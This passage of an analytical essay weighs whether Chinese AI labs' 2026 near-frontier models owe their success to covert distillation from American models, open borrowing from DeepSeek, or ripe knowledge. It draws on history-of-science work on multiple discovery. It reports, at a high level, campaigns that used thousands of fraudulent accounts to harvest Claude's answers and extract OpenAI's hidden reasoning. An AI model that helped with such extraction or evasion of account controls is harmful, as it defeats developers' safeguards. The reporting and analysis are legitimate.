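| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic says it identified the three companies in the February statement from internet addresses, technical data attached to requests, and reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It was watching MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model, and when Anthropic released a new Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within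 24 hours. A company would be taking a risk if it made up claims this specific, but the statement contains only one approximate example of a prompt and no logs, so outsiders have to take the attribution on trust.

The White House had meanwhile broadened the accusation. According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged in an April memo that a deliberate, industrial-scale Chinese campaign had used tens of thousands of proxy accounts.

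With the release of Kimi K3, US officials had a particular model to accuse. On 21 July, five days after the launch, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned on Fox Business that the United States could impose sanctions over models that "are stealing from our great companies". Quartz (2026) reports that the White House accused Moonshot the next day and that Kratsios called large-scale covert distillation unacceptable. According to the summary in OECD's *US Accuses China's Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic Model* (2026), the accusation was that Moonshot had covertly distilled Anthropic's advanced model to develop K3 and had used Nvidia chips that export controls forbid it to have. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious at this point and thought it too soon to judge whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

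In August, eight researchers from seven institutions published work on weaknesses in how American companies protect their models' hidden reasoning. According to The Stack, the work suggested that Moonshot might have found a way to obtain such reasoning, and it also implicated Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The work matters because it doesn't come from a competitor of the accused, though it is more tentative than the American companies' claims.

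The NSA, the FBI and CISA jointly warned about six Chinese companies in September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* lists their advice to American developers, which includes sharing intelligence and altering a model's responses when developers suspect malicious distillation.

The same month, Anthropic described a ten-day period in which Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If "customer" means Moonshot's own users, Claude may have been answering some of their questions. That is a different offence from training on Claude's answers, though a company could do both with the same replies.

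OpenAI followed on 30 September with *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes attempts to extract *protected reasoning*, the working a model does before it answers, which OpenAI hides from customers. OpenAI says that the operators didn't break its encryption or compromise a database. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users, concentrated on 24 and 25 July, after K3's launch. OpenAI put people associated with Moonshot at the core of the campaign but wasn't sure that all the operators were a single actor. It didn't say how many of the users had links to Moonshot or how often the attempts worked. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, points out that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for naming people associated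 with Moonshot.

The numbers in the two companies' accusations are not comparable. Anthropic's count for Alibaba is 1,800 times OpenAI's count for July, but Anthropic counted exchanges that took place, while OpenAI counted attempts to get something much more valuable than an ordinary answer.

In October the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think-tank, collected the claims in a report. The report's web companion, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, gives totals of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. SCSP labels these as allegations that nobody has independently verified. The totals equal the sum of Anthropic's rounded February and June figures, but a reader could easily mistake them for a second measurement.

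OpenAI addressed the subject again on 20 November, naming DeepSeek and people linked to Moonshot. It said it had been acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week.

### Denials and doubts

Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 was the product of distillation. If that is all it denied, both sides could be right, because a company can put some of Claude's answers into its training data and still truthfully say that its model came mostly from its own work.

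China's commerce ministry went further on 9 September, saying that the American accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique. Anthropic also called distillation "a widely used and legitimate training method" in its February statement. Its complaint is about fraudulent accounts and breach of its terms, and the general legitimacy of distillation doesn't rebut that.

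Some Chinese researchers also see a double standard, because the American laboratories trained their models on other people's intellectual property. Music publishers are suing Anthropic, alleging that it copied song lyrics without a licence to train Claude, and Anthropic is arguing fair use. The charge of hypocrisy may affect how much sympathy Anthropic deserves, but it has no bearing on whether Chinese laboratories copied from its models or how much that helped them.

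The accusers have interests that a reader should take into account. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and in its June letter it asked Congress for tighter chip controls and penalties on laboratories that distill. In its February statement, it argued that people wrongly take Chinese progress as a sign that export controls don't work. Crediting that progress to American models supports this position. These interests are a reason to want better evidence, but hardly a reason to think the accounts never existed, especially as OpenAI reports similar activity on its own systems.

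A more interesting doubt comes from SCSP, which accepts most of the allegations and wants stronger protection for American models. It still recognises genuine Chinese engineering gains and warns that "Convergence does not establish causation".

### Whether copying is why they succeeded

What matters is how good each model would have been without the copied material. If $S_1$ is the score of the model as its developer trained it, and $S_0$ is the score it would have had with the same chips, staff and time but no covert data, then copying contributed

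$$S_1 - S_0.$$

The public knows $S_1$ but cannot observe $S_0$. Even perfect proof that a company made 28.8 million requests would leave $S_0$ unknown. The companies evidently thought the data was worth some effort, since they or their suppliers kept replacing the accounts that Anthropic banned. This shows that they expected $S_0$ to be lower than $S_1$, but it does not show how much lower.

The volume of text gives a rough idea of what the data could and couldn't do. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges produced 2,000 tokens. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, its 2025 generation, on about 36 trillion tokens, so the copied text would come to

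$$\frac{28.8\times 10^{6}\times 2{,}000}{36\times 10^{12}} \approx 0.16\%$$

of such a training set. If the exchanges were ten times as long, it would still be under 2%. The general knowledge of language, code and the world that a model gets from its first and longest phase of training must therefore come almost entirely from somewhere else.

Later training needs far less data, however, and a few hundred thousand good examples can matter a great deal at that stage. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to train the smaller Qwen model on R1's answers. Moonshot's alleged 3.4 million exchanges are about four times that number. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of it, although some were grading tasks, and it isn't clear how many examples those are equivalent to.

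I don't think this experiment's result extends to Kimi K3. The student was a small model, and it still finished below its much stronger teacher. K3 came within a few points of its supposed teacher on a broad index and beat it on web-interface code. Imitation alone would not normally take a student past its teacher, though a developer can achieve this by keeping only the teacher's best answers or by adding its own reinforcement learning.

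Part of OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* covers a more recent experiment by the company, and OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) describes the result. Researchers trained two copies of the same student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy was given the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other was given only what an ordinary user sees, including summaries of that reasoning. At first, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better. After further training, it did better only when both copies could use the largest amount of computing power tested. With less, the other copy did better.

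OpenAI takes this as support for protecting hidden reasoning, and it may be right, since attackers can buy computing power too. The experiment suggests that a company's own later training can erase some of the advantage of better copied data. Moonshot says it made K3.1 Pro by spending much more computing power on just that phase. The experiment doesn't estimate the total contribution of distillation, because both student models had a teacher.

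By Anthropic's count, the heaviest copiers did not come closest to the frontier, though one might also expect them to if copying were the main reason for success. Alibaba made more than eight times as many exchanges as Moonshot, and MiniMax made nearly four times as many, but Moonshot's K3 came within a few points of the best American models. This is weak evidence against the hidden-source reading, because the counts are minimums over different periods, the kinds of exchange differed, and Moonshot may have been taking more from OpenAI or through undetected accounts. Still, anyone who treats the large counts as proof of how the laboratories caught up has to explain why those with the most exchanges did not come closest.

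The gap between the countries is similarly hard to interpret. SCSP's chart, which uses an index from the research group Epoch AI, shows Chinese models about 26 points behind in September 2023, about 3 behind in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and about 9 behind by November 2025. The gap widened during 2025 even though American laboratories say distillation attempts became more common that year, but it might have widened more without the copying.

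The argument begins from surprise that companies without enough advanced chips did so well, but the White House says that Moonshot possessed banned chips. *The Economist* also cites a Reuters report that the Trump administration believed DeepSeek had trained a model in Inner Mongolia on Nvidia's advanced Blackwell processors. If these claims are true, the companies had more computing power than people thought, and less of their success needs to be explained by a hidden teacher. Smuggled chips would be a hidden common cause too, but they would not supply knowledge.

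Distillation still requires chips. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the accusing companies, writes that a student model's capabilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer obtains and partly on the computing power available to train it. Anthropic likewise says that extraction at scale requires advanced chips. Like the Soviet physicists who received American bomb secrets, a company that distills successfully must already be fairly capable.

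The accusations also point to several sources, rather than the single input that would explain all the successes on the hidden-source view. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba used Claude as a teacher. OpenAI says that DeepSeek and people around Moonshot targeted its models, and Google says that somebody has been trying to extract its models but doesn't say who. Each accuser can see only the traffic on its own systems, so each tends to find that its own model was the teacher. Anthropic's published counts cover three of the six companies behind the year's flagship releases, and leave out Z.ai, Tencent and Xiaomi.

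Claude could be a common source for the companies that Anthropic names. But they asked it for different things, the largest campaign was nearly 200 times the size of the smallest, and at least two of the companies may have also trained on another model's answers. The companies seem to have shared aSpractice of training on other models' answers more than a single secret source. If so, each still had to turn its own collection of answers into a working model. The hidden-source reading would then also involve several separate achievements, though easier ones than the ripe-knowledge reading requires.

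## The view that the laboratories learned openly from one another

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models along with papers that explain how it built them, and every other Chinese laboratory can download both. On the open-borrowing reading, this shared public source explains much of why so many near-frontier models appeared together.

### Galton's problem

Anthropologists ran into the same difficulty in the 1880s, with marriage customs in place of AI models. The English anthropologist Edward Tylor tabulated the customs of about 350 peoples to find out which ones went together. Tylor, in *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889), reported that more than thirty of these peoples named a father after his child, so that the father of a boy called Bobon became Pabobon. Among about fifty, a husband had to avoid his wife's relatives. If the two customs were unrelated,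 one would expect to find them together in about

$$\frac{30\times 50}{350}\approx 4$$

peoples. Tylor found them together in fourteen, and he took such coincidences as evidence of causes that act on all mankind.

According to *Parasites and politics*, the statistician Francis Galton objected in the discussion of Tylor's paper that customs from a common source are duplicate copies of one original. If one people had adopted both customs and thirteen others had got the pair from them, by descent or through neighbours, Tylor would have had one case and thirteen copies, and one case can't show that either custom tends to produce the other. Anthropologists call this *Galton's problem*.

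Researchers still make this mistake. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* counts over 13,000 papers that mention cross-national work in their titles or abstracts, and the standard method treats each nation as a separate data point. One much-cited finding of this kind is that countries with more infectious disease are politically more conservative. According to *From Text to Thought*, the link is no longer statistically significant once researchers control for shared language families and regions. The link could still be real, but the researchers no longer have evidence for it, because they had fewer independent cases than countries.

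Open learning weakens the evidence for both of the other readings. If five of the six companies with strong models worked from DeepSeek's papers, their success shows only that a capable group can build such a model with DeepSeek's help, not that any capable group could build one. The clustering also doesn't support the hidden-source reading, in which the companies learned from a secret source. Galton might well have agreed that they shared something, but a public source would produce the same clustering.

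However, the view that the laboratories learned openly from one another needs its own evidence. Galton raised the possibility that Tylor's peoples had copied one another, but he did not show that they had.

It can also be hard to tell open borrowing from ripe knowledge, since anything a company publishes soon becomes widely available. If the knowledge was ripe, other groups would soon have made the same advance without the publication, whereas groups that depended on borrowing would have needed much longer.

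### How GPT-3 spread

In May 2020 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-3, an earlier language model with 175 billion parameters, but did not release the weights. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 study by Ben Cottier for Rethink Priorities, traces how other organisations came to have similar models and tries to estimate the delay.

Cottier uses *diffusion* for any case in which somebody acquires something that another party already has, such as a trained model, a dataset or an algorithm. It can happen in several ways:

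- **Open publication.** The original developer releases the thing or permits somebody else to.
- **Replication.** Another developer trains a model from scratch with an identical architecture, and its performance on the same tests is within 2% of the original's.
- **Incremental research.** Another developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.

Cottier also lists *multiple discovery*, in which neither party gets the idea from the other, though he notes that both have probably drawn on some of the same earlier work.

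He studied nine models in detail, including GPT-3. In a wider search, he found nine GPT-3-like models that other developers had made before anyone replicated GPT-3, all through incremental research. To qualify, a model had to use at least $10^{23}$ calculations in training, about a third of GPT-3's total. The first successful replication, Meta's OPT-175B, did not appear until May 2022.

Cottier doubts that multiple discovery played much part. His best guess is that, without OpenAI's papers, somebody else would have taken another six months to build a model as capable as GPT-3 or to find the *scaling laws* behind it, which describe how a model improves as its developer adds data, parameters and computing power. Nobody announced a comparable model for a year, which was long enough to start one from scratch. Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push"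 to DeepMind's own efforts. Based on the trend in training computation, Cottier estimates that GPT-3 arrived about 11 months early.

Cottier's six-month estimate is loose, with a range of one to eighteen months that covers both a near tie and a long wait. The case could also count as what Merton called a forestalled multiple, since he meant the term to cover a discovery that somebody else would have made six months later. DeepMind seems to have been working on predecessors of its Gopher model before GPT-3 appeared, and it finished Gopher, which was better than GPT-3, only seven months afterwards. Borrowing from GPT-3 may therefore have saved other laboratories only a few months.

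The main obstacle for other developers was a lack of computing power, followed by a shortage of people who knew how to train models of this size. Rethink Priorities puts the cost of GPT-3's final training run at about $12 million. Meta's run two years later cost about $1.7 million, partly because it used much more efficient chips. Publicity about what GPT-3 could do helped the followers more than computing power from sponsors or free software for training large models. Google and DeepMind already had the chips and the engineers, but in Cottier's view they had not realized how useful such a model would be.

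Cottier calls one part of this process a *diffusion cascade*, in which each released tool, dataset or smaller model makes the next group's work easier, even if the original developer never releases its own model. He knew of no theft or leak of a GPT-3-like model, although a successful theft might never come to light. The case shows that near-copies of a closed model can spread to many companies without any known theft. But the spread took a year or two, whereas the Chinese laboratories of 2026 were only months behind.

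### What the laboratories took from DeepSeek

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts that many Chinese laboratories first built on the open-weight Llama model from the American company Meta, and on its architecture. DeepSeek has written that its own first large language model, from 2023, largely followed Llama's design.

By the end of 2024 DeepSeek had a design worth borrowing, a *mixture of experts*. In this design, a layer contains sub-networks called experts, and the model sends each word to only a few of them, so a very large model can run with fairly little computation. Developers outside China had used the idea before, but Meinhardt and colleagues call DeepSeek's version particularly effective. It has many small experts, plus some that process every word.

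Some people in the industry think the other laboratories took a great deal from DeepSeek. AI Proem's *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter article from early 2026, reports their view that DeepSeek supplies a base model close to the frontier while the others concentrate on *post-training*, the later phase in which a model learns how to behave. One person said that people at their organisation believed months of experiments could produce worse results than waiting for DeepSeek's next release. As examples, the article cites claims, which it calls unverified, that Moonshot built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek V3 and Z.ai built GLM-5 on DeepSeek V3.2.

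The companies' technical documents support this for the design but not for the weights. Kimi K2.5 is a further-trained version of Kimi K2, and Moonshot's 2025 report on K2 describes its architecture as similar to DeepSeek V3's. Z.ai states that GLM-5 uses DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a method from V3.2 in which the model looks back at only the most relevant of the earlier words. But the models differ in size and in how much text their developers trained them on:

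| Model | Total parameters | Parameters active per token | Text in the first phase of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion tokens |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion tokens |

A developer that continued training DeepSeek's weights would get a model of the same size. There are ways to enlarge a finished model, but a company that did this would hardly need to train on another 15 or 28 trillion tokens. Moonshot and Z.ai evidently borrowed parts of the design and carried out the expensive first phase of training themselves. For Galton's purposes, Kimi K2's training is a separate case, although its architecture is largely a copy.

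Z.ai developed GLM-130B with Tsinghua University in 2022, before DeepSeek existed. Rethink Priorities judged that the model was probably better than GPT-3.

A commenter on the newsletter asked why GLM and Kimi models beat DeepSeek's on benchmarks if their developers just wait for DeepSeek. The obvious answer is that they add better post-training to a similar base, in which case their lead comes from work they did not borrow from DeepSeek.

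AI Proem itself warns against overstating one company's role. It notes that Moonshot trained K2.5 on roughly 15 trillion additional tokens of text and images, and that Z.ai built its own software to speed up reinforcement learning. Neither would have been necessary if the companies had only been repackaging DeepSeek's work.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese models as well. Thinking Machines, the American laboratory that used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data, has since released its first model, Inkling, which has about a trillion parameters. Inkling therefore relies partly on Moonshot's work. Moonshot had taken much of its architecture from DeepSeek, which had started from Meta's. Counting all four companies as independent successes would repeat Tylor's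 mistake.

### What papers leave out

One objection is that papers don't contain enough to work from. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists trying to build the TEA laser, a new kind of gas laser. He found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. The people who succeeded had been in contact with a laboratory that already had one. Scholars call this kind of know-how *tacit knowledge*, because the people who have it can't fully write it down and often don't know which parts of it matter.

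Training a large model takes a lot of know-how. Meta's paper on OPT-175B reports at least 35 manual restarts after hardware failures in two months. One researcher told Cottier that a developer needs enough computing power to train the model several times, since the first attempt will probably fail. Cottier estimates that the core team for a GPT-3-like model needs at least two years of combined experience with models of a billion parameters or more, so four people with six months each would have enough. This know-how is hard to get from a paper, but it isn't necessarily rare.

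Laboratories also learn from one another's released weights. These fill in design details that a paper may leave out, though they don't show which other designs the developer tried and abandoned.

Released code conveys more of the practical detail. OpenAI did not publish the software it used to train GPT-3, but Nvidia released a package called Megatron-LM that did much the same job, and Meta used it for OPT-175B. Meta then published its logbook of the training run, including the failures. In February 2025 DeepSeek released several of its own tools, including one for moving data between experts on different chips. A laboratory that adopts such a tool benefits from its developers' experience without having to repeat it.

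There is less evidence that techniques spread through staff movement. Lambert and AI Proem both report that researchers move between the Chinese laboratories, but neither identifies a technique that spread this way. Such moves could explain how know-how spreads among the Chinese laboratories, but they explain much less about how any of them would learn what Anthropic knows. Engineers who change jobs may legally use what they have learned but may not take their employer's files, and outsiders can't easily tell which has happened.

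### What open borrowing leaves unexplained

DeepSeek's papers and weights are public, yet most of the laboratories that did well with them are in China. Meinhardt and colleagues found that in December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above the best American open-weight model on Chatbot Arena (now called Arena). American developers of open models could have used the same material. The comparison is a little unfair to the United States, because its strongest laboratories sell closed models and may borrow from DeepSeek without saying so. It still suggests that the successful companies had something besides access to DeepSeek's work.

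Lambert and Brand say in *Open models recap*, a podcast from the week after Kimi K3's launch, that American companies are now finding out how much institutional expertise it takes to train a model that people actually use. If a company could catch up just by training on a strong model's outputs, they argue, anyone could match K3 by doing that with K3's. Their argument is against covert distillation as a full explanation, but it applies equally to open borrowing.

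Lambert suspects that Chinese laboratories get more out of each dollar, but he doesn't know why. An engineer at Moonshot suggested to him that it helps to be catching up rather than leading. Lambert also thinks the laboratories had far more computing power for this generation of models than for the last, partly through smuggled chips and chips in other countries. And because they have few paying customers, they can use more of it for training. None of these advantages is knowledge learned from another laboratory, so shared knowledge can't explain all of the laboratories' success.

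American and Chinese laboratories may also learn from the same purchased data. According to people who spoke to AI Proem off the record, an American laboratory might pay about $10 million for a set of expert-labelled training data and get one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese laboratories could then buy part of the same set for $1–2 million. If this is common, American and Chinese models have learned from some of the same human experts, and their answers could resemble each other without any distillation. However, the laboratories that Lambert and Brand visited in April seemed to use surprisingly little outside data. Brand isn't sure how far to trust what they were told, and by July the two were hearing of new Chinese companies that wanted to buy outside data.

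Lambert and Brand put Moonshot and Z.ai ahead of DeepSeek in July, and open borrowing does not easily explain that lead either. The two companies can't have learned from DeepSeek what it didn't know, and OpenAI and Anthropic, which were further ahead, do not publish their training recipes. Moonshot must have advanced from DeepSeek's level to K3's in some other way, whether through its own research, data it bought, or covert distillation from the closed American models.

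## What a count of successes can and cannot show

Supporters of all three readings cite the number of laboratories that succeeded. Scholars have counted cases of multiple discovery in science for a century, but they have rarely known what number to divide their counts by, and anyone who counts successful AI laboratories has the same problem.

### How common multiples are

Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber collected 264 multiples. Merton's 1961 paper sorts them by the number of discoverers, with two in 179 cases, three in 51, four in 17, five in 6, and six or more in 11. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later assembled a bigger collection over about a decade. Li and colleagues count 1,434 cases in it, dated between 1350 and 1990, and call it the largest to date. Simonton's best-known analysis, published in 1979, used 579 cases, according to *Abstracts 1-199*, a set of summaries of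 his own papers.

A list of simultaneous discoveries cannot show how common they are. Calculating their rate requires a count of all the discoveries in a field, including those that only one person made. The economist Matt Clancy reviews several attempts to estimate this rate in *How common is independent discovery?*

| What the researchers counted | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists' current projects on which a rival had already got there first | 1966 | 1.2% |
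| Proteins whose structure more than one team was working out | 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Lasting new terms in evolutionary medicine that two or more papers introduced in the same year | 2007–2011 | 5.6% |
| US patent disputes over who invented first, per granted application | 1998–2014 | 0.02% |

The protein figure, from the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, is probably the best of these. Structural biologists deposit a finished protein model in a shared databank, usually before they publish, and the databank keeps it confidential until publication. The records therefore include teams that had done the work but were beaten to publication, whom a historian would normally never hear about.

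The patent figure comes from a proceeding called an interference. Until 2013, the United States was unusual in giving a patent to the first person to invent something, even if somebody else had filed first, so two applications for the same invention led to an interference. There were 1,329 interference decisions in the period, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications. The count leaves out inventors who dropped their plans when they found a rival's patent, as some surely did.

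The survey figure of 1.2% covers projects that were still in progress. If the average project was half finished, the risk over a whole project was about 2.5%. Yet 63% of the same scientists said that a rival had beaten them at least once in their careers. Both figures can be right, since someone who completes forty projects at a risk of 2.5% each has a 64% chance of losing at least one race. Someone can therefore make multiples look common or rare by choosing whether to quote the figure for careers or the one for projects.

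Clancy also applies these rates to discoveries that somebody fails to make. Suppose a scientist drops an idea, and the chance of anyone else publishing it is 2–3% a year. The chance that nobody publishes it within twenty years is then 54–67%. For a typical paper, this is far from Merton's claim that every discovery is a potential multiple.

The famous cases give a different impression because they are a biased sample. Historians write about discoveries that turned out to matter, and scientists can often see in advance which problems matter, so more of them work on those. Hill and Stein estimated how many citations each protein structure was likely to bring, using only what was known before anyone started work on it. The promising proteins attracted far more teams, and the most popular group had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. Priority disputes probably add to the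 bias because they leave letters and lawsuits for historians to find.

Clancy calculates that if there is a 10% chance each year that a rival makes a discovery, the chance that nobody makes it in twenty years is 12%. He concludes that there is a lot of redundancy in ideas whose importance people can see beforehand, and little in the rest. A near-frontier AI model belongs with the famous cases of multiple discovery, because by 2026 companies already knew that such a model would be valuable, and several of the richest companies in China were trying to build one. The low rates of multiple discovery for ordinary papers and patents are therefore no reason to be suspicious when several laboratories succeed.

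Clancy describes a study of what happened when the First World War cut off scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and its partners. Before 1914, the titles of papers from the two sides were about as similar as titles from within one country. This similarity fell every year during the war. If the state of existing knowledge alone had kept their research similar, a few years of late journals and cancelled conferences should have made little difference. The war also gave each side new problems to work on, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of contact, but it suggests that a good part of the similarity between distant groups comes from reading each other's work.

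### Multiples by chance

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples. Some get an apple to themselves, and others find they are holding another man's hand. Two men often grasp the same apple, though nobody would call it inevitable that they should.

The mathematics is that of the *Poisson distribution*. Suppose that many people each have a small chance of making a certain discovery, that their chances are independent, and that on average $m$ of them succeed. The probability that exactly $k$ people make it is

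$$P(k)=\frac{e^{-m}m^k}{k!}.$$

With $m=1$, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have one, and 26% have two or more. Of the discoveries that are made, 58% are singletons and 42% are multiples. Multiples can therefore be common even when more than a third of possible discoveries are never made.

Simonton tested this model in 1978 and found that it predicted almost all of the variation in the counts of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. He concluded that progress was largely undetermined, because the probability of discovery was too low to prevent a large proportion of total failures. He also concluded that luck mattered too much for the theory of great genius to do any better than determinism.

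Li and colleagues reexamined Merton's counts and found that they contradict the Poisson model. Comparing the counts with the model shows how both conclusions are possible. In the table, each model's predictions add up to Merton's 264 cases.

| Discoverers | Merton's cases | Poisson model, $m=1$ | Model in which $m$ varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 184 | 185 |
| 3 | 51 | 61 | 55 |
| 4 | 17 | 15 | 17 |
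| 5 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0.6 | 2 |

The Poisson model fits well for discoveries with two, three or four discoverers, which make up 94% of the cases, but poorly for those with more. It predicts less than one discovery with six or more discoverers, while Merton's data contain eleven. Statisticians call this excess of very large cases a *long tail*. Five or six successful laboratories would fall in the range where the model fits poorly.

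The last column drops the assumption that all discoveries are equally likely. Instead, $m$ follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.43, so most discoveries have a low $m$ and a few have a high one. This gives $P(k)=0.7\times0.3^k$, which fits somewhat better but still predicts too few of the largest multiples. It also implies that 70% of possible discoveries are never made, compared with 37% under the Poisson model. Merton's counts can't settle which figure is closer to the truth, because they leave out discoveries that nobody made. Whether discoveries are inevitable depends on this figure, which in turn depends on the choice of model.

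A long tail doesn't show what caused it either. In 1943 the mathematician William Feller pointed out that two different processes can produce the same long-tailed distribution. If a few factory workers have most of the accidents, they may have been more accident-prone from the start, or each accident may have made the next one more likely. Likewise, a discovery may have nine discoverers because the problem was ripe and many people were working on it, or because the first success helped the others along, as borrowing would, and a tally of discoverers can look the same in both cases.

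### Papers that replace the same predecessor

Li and colleagues wanted a larger and less selective sample than historians can assemble by hand, so they used citations. Their measure, the *disruption index*, sorts the later papers that cite a given paper or the works it refers to. Let $N_i$ be the number that cite the paper but none of its references, $N_j$ the number that cite both, and $N_k$ the number that cite only the references. Then

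$$D=\frac{N_i-N_j}{N_i+N_j+N_k}.$$

A score near 1 means that later authors cite the new paper and have stopped citing what came before it. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement Between a Paper and Its Most Cited*, explain why the score mostly reflects whether the paper displaces a single older work. On average, a paper's most-cited reference receives about 40% of all citations to its references, so a paper can hardly score well without displacing that one.

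Li and colleagues tested Merton's idea on 12,564 papers from 1900 to 2020 that had at least 100 citations and a score above 0.2. They grouped papers that shared the same most-cited reference and treated each group as a multiple discovery. The number of papers per group had a long tail, as did the number of discoverers per discovery in Merton's list, in Simonton's list, and in 880 cases from the Protein Data Bank. Li and colleagues conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions.

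That conclusion goes further than the data. All four collections contain only successes, and in the model with varying $m$, a long tail can occur even if most possible discoveries never happen. The evidence that grouped papers address the same problem is also fairly weak. Li and colleagues report that highly disruptive papers share a field with their most-cited reference 62% of the time, against 1.5% for random pairs. But they divide all of science into only 292 fields, and two papers can both belong to molecular biology without answering the same question.

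Even if two papers answer the same question and replace the same predecessor, they may not be independent. The index doesn't show whether one author had read the other's work or heard about it at a conference. Li and colleagues' own example is ambiguous. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing both showed, by different methods, that no mechanical procedure can decide every question in logic. The article presents them in one place as independent discoverers who both built on Kurt Gödel, and in another as a case of Turing displacing Church. Historians couldn't have learned from later citations that Turing worked independently; they know it from the dates and the testimony of people around him.

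Every case in this dataset also has a common source, because the method identifies two papers as a multiple by their citations to the same earlier work. Such cases can show that a published idea often leads several groups to the next step, but not that the groups would have taken that step without it.

*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2018) describes simultaneous proofs that followed a public "unlocking idea". Bernhard Riemann set out a plan for proving the prime number theorem in 1859, and two mathematicians completed it independently in 1896. A breakthrough on the gaps between prime numbers in 2005 led to independent advances by Yitang Zhang and James Maynard in 2013. In both cases the common source is on record, and the later work is still a genuine achievement. Whitty's best example without an obvious recent source is the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence published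 posthumously in the work of Takakazu Seki in Japan in 1712 and Jacob Bernoulli in Switzerland in 1713.

The index also hides some real multiples. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (Kim, Kojaku and Ahn, 2025) considers two papers that announce the same breakthrough. Suppose a hundred later papers cite both and nothing older. If neither of the two cites the other, both have the maximum score of 1. If the first adds a reference to the second, each later paper now cites both the first paper and one of its references, so the first paper's score drops to −1. Authors who learn of a rival's result just before publication often add such a reference, so a method that keeps only high scores will tend to lose those pairs.

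Kim and colleagues propose a measure that uses the wider citation network, so that a single link makes little difference. They looked at the ten papers on which their measure and the old one disagreed most, and all ten involved a simultaneous breakthrough. However, they count a breakthrough as simultaneous even when the same authors publish one finding in two papers, which is not independent discovery. Their measure is therefore better than the old one at identifying simultaneous discoveries, but no better at establishing that they were independent.

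### Five successes out of five

Historical rates can't show which explanation is right for the Chinese laboratories. One can instead take each explanation in turn and ask how probable the observed successes would be if it were true. Dividing one such probability by another gives the *likelihood ratio*. By Bayes' theorem, someone who compares two explanations should update by the rule

$$\text{odds after}=\text{likelihood ratio}\times\text{odds before}.$$

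Suppose five laboratories try to build a near-frontier model and all five succeed. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured these chances.

| Explanation | Assumptions | Probability of five successes |
|---|---|---|
| Ripe knowledge | Each laboratory succeeds with chance 0.6 | $0.6^5=0.078$ |
| Separate thefts | Each laboratory needs a theft of its own, which succeeds with chance 0.2 | $0.2^5=0.0003$ |
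| One shared source | A source exists with chance 0.2, and each laboratory then succeeds with chance 0.9. Without it, none does | $0.2\times0.9^5=0.118$ |

The count is strong evidence against separate thefts. Compared with separate thefts, ripe knowledge makes five successes 243 times as probable, and one shared source makes them 369 times as probable. The intuition that so many companies can't all have stolen their way to success is therefore partly right, because five difficult thefts would all have to succeed.

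This argument depends on the thefts being difficult. Linwei Ding needed a job at Google and a year of uploads to take the files he took, and it would be surprising if five companies had each found such a person. Getting answers out of Claude through resellers seems to have been much easier. If each laboratory, acting independently, had a 0.9 chance of buying enough answers and succeeding with them, the probability of five successes would be 0.59. So the count is evidence against five separate thefts of secrets or weights, but hardly any evidence against five separate distillation campaigns.

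The likelihood ratio of ripe knowledge to a shared source is 0.078/0.118, or 0.66. Even prior odds would therefore become about three to two in favour of a shared source. This small preference depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the chance of success with ripe knowledge is 0.7, the ratio becomes 1.4 and favours ripe knowledge. If it is 0.5, the ratio is 0.26.

The comparison is lopsided, because the shared-source row includes a 0.2 chance that the source exists, while ripeness is certain in the ripe-knowledge row. Moving the 0.2 into the odds before the evidence makes five successes favour the source by more than seven to one, but the source then starts at a disadvantage and the final odds are the same. Ripeness also needs a probability, and including one changes the result.

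### Ripeness as a common cause

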